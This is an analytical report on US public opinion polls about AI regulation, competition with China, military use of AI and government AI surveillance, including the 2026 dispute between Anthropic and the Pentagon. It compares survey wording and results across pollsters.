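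People may still support regulation after hearing an argument against it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey by a University of Maryland research centre. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. Harm to innovation is less serious than a Chinese lead, so this does not contradict the other results.

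A randomised experiment could settle how much the loss named in a question affects people's answers, which comparing separate polls cannot do. A pollster would ask a random half of a sample whether they want safety rules "even if AI develops more slowly" and the other half whether they want them "even if China takes the lead", keeping everything else the same. With 2,000 respondents, and weighting that halves the effective sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a fall like the 16-point one in the New Majority survey. The experiment would be just as useful outside the United States, because all the trade-off results above come from Americans, and people in countries without a lead in AI may choose differently.

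### People who want both

Many people want both safety rules and an American lead. In Gallup's survey, 80% chose safety rules over speed and 79% wanted an American lead, so at least 59% of respondents wanted both (80 + 79 − 100). In its March 2025 survey, Change Research also found majorities for stricter rules, keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

These views conflict only if safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, and respondents may not believe they would. They may also expect the country to stay ahead by restricting China. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 60% to 66% of likely voters supported each of three chip security bills. One of them, which would press allied countries to match American controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, had support from 77% of Republicans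 and 59% of Democrats.

Vigers and Lall reported that 42% of Americans preferred advancing AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only the closest allies and 14% alone. An agreement that also bound China would face doubt, since 74% of respondents in the New Majority survey had no trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with international limits on AI, and only 4% had a great deal of trust.

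## Government use of AI for surveillance

Most Americans oppose their government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens, but most accept monitoring of people suspected of terrorism or under criminal investigation. They are more divided by party on whether an AI company should be allowed to refuse to let the military use its products for surveillance. Pollsters asked about this because of a dispute in early 2026.

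### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply AI models to the Pentagon, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted is illegal. He also said that no company would dictate the Pentagon's operational decisions.

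In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, shutting it out of military contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would.

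### Statements and choices in the same survey

Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults for the think tank ITIF on February 25, the day before Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demand. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports, for two subjects, both how people responded to a single statement and what they chose when given options.

| Position | Form | All | Democrats | Republicans |
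|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment | Statement | 70% | 74% | 71% |
| AI mass surveillance is too dangerous (or necessary for safety) | Choice | 54% | 63% | 45% |
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used | Statement | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies may restrict their technology (or must give the military full access) | Choice | 53% | 58% | 43% |

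The majorities shrink by 14 to 16 points when respondents can choose an alternative. On surveillance, 30% said it is necessary for safety, and on company limits, 29% chose the opposing side. Much of the disagreement between the parties also does not show up in responses to the statements. Republicans and Democrats were three points apart on the Fourth Amendment statement, which concerns protection against unreasonable searches, but 18 points apart on whether mass surveillance is too dangerous or necessary. Even so, slightly more Republicans called it too dangerous (45%) than necessary (40%).

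Part of the drop on surveillance may come from the subject of the question rather than its form. The statement was about monitoring without a warrant, and someone can consider that unconstitutional but still think some large-scale monitoring is necessary. On another question in the survey, 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant. Republicans chose this slightly more often than Democrats (51% to 45%).

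Even larger majorities say they are concerned about AI surveillance. Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Rocco (2026) reported in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 76% of them were concerned that AI tools could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens. The title goes further than this figure, because people can be concerned about surveillance without wanting to limit it. In the ITIF survey, 53% were "very concerned" about government mass surveillance using AI, so only about half the public seems to feel strongly. The sponsor of the March poll had also taken a side, since its president and vice president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation of Anthropic.

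### Whether companies may refuse the military

By March, other pollsters were asking who should decide how the military uses AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants. The wording of the second option is somewhat unfavorable to the Pentagon, which had asked to use the tools for any lawful purpose. Respondents who expected AI to harm society sided with the companies by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to do good were about evenly divided.

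Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters and included compromise as an option. It found that 42% said the company should decide regardless of what the military wants, 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. The share siding with the company is close to YouGov's, but the share siding with the military is eight points lower, so some people who would otherwise side with the military may prefer a compromise.

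The gap between the parties widened as the questions dealt more directly with the dispute. Across the three surveys, 58% to 78% of Democrats sided with the company, compared with 14% to 43% of Republicans.

| Survey | Sides offered | Democrats for the company | Republicans for the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | AI companies or the military | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| YouGov, March | AI companies or the military | 64% | 24% | 40 |
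| Change Research, March | Anthropic or Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The last question named Hegseth, so answers probably depended partly on respondents' views of the Trump administration. Timing may also matter, since the February survey came before the designation. The surveys also sampled different populations, so it is impossible to tell from the table how much each factor contributed.

The Change Research question also provides little evidence of opinion on surveillance. It described Anthropic's rules as preventing misuse, and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defense without conditions. Some Trump voters who commented objected on other grounds, arguing that a company that accepts government money cannot then dictate how the government uses what it bought.

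In the ITIF survey, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many relied mostly on the pollster's short description. Among respondents aware of the dispute, 50% considered penalizing Anthropic to be government overreach and 35% considered it necessary for national security. The same memo's main findings list 47% and 29% for the same two views, presumably among the whole sample. News coverage after the designation will have reached more people, so the February figures may not reflect current opinion.

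People can also side with an AI company against the Pentagon without trusting the company. When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, 14% chose the military, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. Voters in a Fox News poll considered big technology companies a greater threat than big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). In another Fox News poll, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Many of the Change Research respondents who rejected all the options offered wanted Congress to set the rules.

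### Military operations and citizens' data

Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology, once for military operations and once for analyzing citizens' personal data. These two questions separate the military side of the dispute from the surveillance side better than the others do.

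| Group | Military: agree | Military: disagree | Citizens' data: agree | Citizens' data: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 53% | 29% | 66% |
| Democrats | 27% | 67% | 23% | 74% |
| Independents | 27% | 62% | 17% | 76% |
| Republicans | 55% | 36% | 40% | 52% |

Republicans supported government compulsion for military operations by 19 points but opposed it for citizens' data by 12 points. Democrats opposed both by wide margins. Republicans therefore seem less likely to support the government's position when it involves surveillance of Americans than when it involves military use.

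The two questions differed in the background information respondents read, as well as in the use of AI. Before the military question, respondents read that the Pentagon wanted to maintain an advantage over "countries like China and Russia", and that companies objected to weapons that kill without human approval. Before the data question, they read that the government wanted to identify national security threats, with no country named, and that companies objected to analysis of location tracking, web browsing and phone records. Some Republicans may have responded to the mention of foreign rivals or to the list of personal records.

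These were agree/disagree questions, and people tend to agree with statements. The majority had to disagree to oppose compulsion, so true opposition may be slightly larger than the poll shows. This makes the result more convincing than a similar majority agreeing with a statement against surveillance.

*Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), from the poll's sponsor, Demand Progress, describes the results too broadly, as opposition to these uses of AI. The questions were about forcing companies to cooperate, and a voter could oppose that while accepting surveillance with software that the government built itself or bought from a willing supplier.

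Data for Progress also asked about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits some surveillance without a warrant. Twelve percent wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, 37% wanted to renew it only with limits on buying Americans' personal information from data brokers, and 37% did not want it renewed. Among Republicans, 41% chose renewal with limits. The issue is relevant to the Anthropic dispute because AI makes it easier to analyze large collections of purchased records, and people may call that analysis mass surveillance even where it is legal.

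### Who the government watches, and when

Public acceptance of surveillance can depend as much on who is monitored as on the technology used. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, 75% found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 24% found it acceptable to monitor that of US citizens. The question did not mention AI. YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) asked 1,131 people the same question a year earlier.

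| Group whose online activity the government monitors | Acceptable, 2025 | Acceptable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 84% | 75% |
| Citizens of countries hostile to the US | 68% | 61% |
| Politicians | 66% | 54% |
| Illegal immigrants | 65% | 56% |
| Government workers | 57% | 46% |
| Political activists | 46% | 41% |
| Journalists | 35% | 29% |
| Legal immigrants | 34% | 28% |
| US citizens | 28% | 24% |

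About twice as many people accept monitoring politicians and government workers as accept monitoring "U.S. citizens", even though most politicians and government workers are citizens. In 2026, 69% also accepted monitoring suspected domestic extremists. The share who would accept monitoring at least some citizens is therefore higher than the 24% who accepted it for "U.S. citizens". That 24% probably reflects how people feel about monitoring citizens in general, themselves included.

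Acceptance fell for 11 of the 12 groups that appeared in both surveys and rose by one point for children. The margin of error on a change between surveys is about 5 points, so the falls for suspected terrorists, politicians and government workers are unlikely to be due to chance, but the four-point fall for US citizens could be. YouGov also lengthened the list from 12 groups to 20, adding groups such as pregnant women and people who attend protests. Thinking about these groups may have made some respondents warier of monitoring in general.

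Answers to a question worded the same way in 2025 and 2026 suggest that opinion changed. The share who would sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism fell from 42% to 34%, while the share who would not rose from 33% to 38%. Distrust of the current government is one possible reason. The share who thought surveillance had increased since Donald Trump took office rose from 48% to 60%.

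People also distinguish between agencies. In the 2026 survey, 31% said technology companies should never share customers' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement when it asks, compared with 16% for the FBI.

Public support for surveillance depends about as much on legal process as on the target. YouGov listed 13 kinds of information about a US citizen and asked when the government may monitor each. For 12 of them, a majority said the government may do so only when the person is under investigation for a crime. The exception was medical records, which 45% said the government may never monitor. For facial recognition in public, 52% would accept it only during an investigation, 9% would always accept it and 26% would never accept it.

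Support for banning police use of facial recognition barely changed between 2025, when 42% were in favor and 36% against, and 2026, when 43% were in favor and 35% against. A ban would also cover investigations, where 61% accept government use of the technology. These results are compatible, since the respondents who gave both answers could be as few as 4% of the sample. People are much less tolerant when anyone can use the technology. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 78% said publicly available AI tools should not be able to identify private individuals in images without their consent.

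Opposition is weaker when a question gives a security purpose and does not say who the target is. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 45% of adults in favor of the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% against. Republicans supported it by 61% to 23%, and Democrats opposed it by 60% to 30%. Respondents could easily have pictured foreign enemies or the perimeter of a military base. In the Data for Progress poll, most Republicans opposed compelling companies to help analyze citizens' data. The contrast suggests that many Republicans object more to surveillance of citizens than to the use of AI in surveillance.

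Quinnipiac dialed random telephone numbers, while the other surveillance polls here interviewed people online, which could explain some of the difference in results. It may also explain why Quinnipiac and Data for Progress found opposite age patterns. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z, the youngest adults, opposed military surveillance with AI by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers supported it by 53% to 36%. In Data for Progress's poll of likely voters, 37% of those under 45 were willing to compel companies to help analyze citizens' data, compared with 25% of older people. The two polls asked different questions, but online panels are also less reliable for young people, so Quinnipiac's finding about age is safer to rely on.

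### Whether foreign rivals change these views

The clearest evidence that rivalry changes opinion on military AI comes from polling on autonomous weapons. In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, 53% supported developing them and 32% were opposed (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The headline of Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other nations in general.

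The shift resembles the one in the New Majority survey, where support for limiting AI fell after voters read about China. In a Gallup poll, 87% of Americans said foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

In the ITIF survey, most people who supported research on AI weapons did not want them deployed. The survey found that 71% agreed that the country should research and develop AI weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. When respondents chose among policies, 49% wanted to research the weapons but not deploy them, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even research.

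In the same survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, as did 81% of each party. Quinnipiac University found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%. Many Republicans may want AI to propose targets and a person to approve them.

These results may not carry over to surveillance. An American who dislikes autonomous weapons might still want them for defense if a rival builds them. It is less obvious how monitoring Americans would counter a rival's surveillance of its own population. People can also worry about both their own government's surveillance and other nations' military use of AI. In the ITIF survey, 53% were very concerned about their own government using AI for mass surveillance, and the same share were very concerned about other nations using AI militarily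 against the United States. Republicans were somewhat more concerned about other nations (55%) than about surveillance (48%), while Democrats were slightly more concerned about surveillance (59%) than about other nations (55%).

Two poll questions weakly suggest that naming rival countries makes little difference to support for compelling AI companies. Data for Progress mentioned China and Russia before its military question, and 55% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats supported compulsion. The ITIF survey asked about using emergency laws to force companies to comply, and 54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats were in favor. The survey's memo mentions no rival country in describing that question. However, the proposals are not identical, and different firms ran the polls.

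None of these polls measures whether people would accept more government surveillance at home in order to beat China in AI, and no other known poll does. The closest questions are about crime and terrorism. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 59% called collecting and analyzing Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, and 20% called it justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime. But when YouGov asked about giving up privacy on the premise that this would reduce crime and terrorism, opponents led by only 38% to 34%. The premise that surveillance would let the US beat China might narrow the gap in the same way. A pollster could also present China as a reason to oppose surveillance, as Senator Cruz did when he described surveillance as one of China's values.
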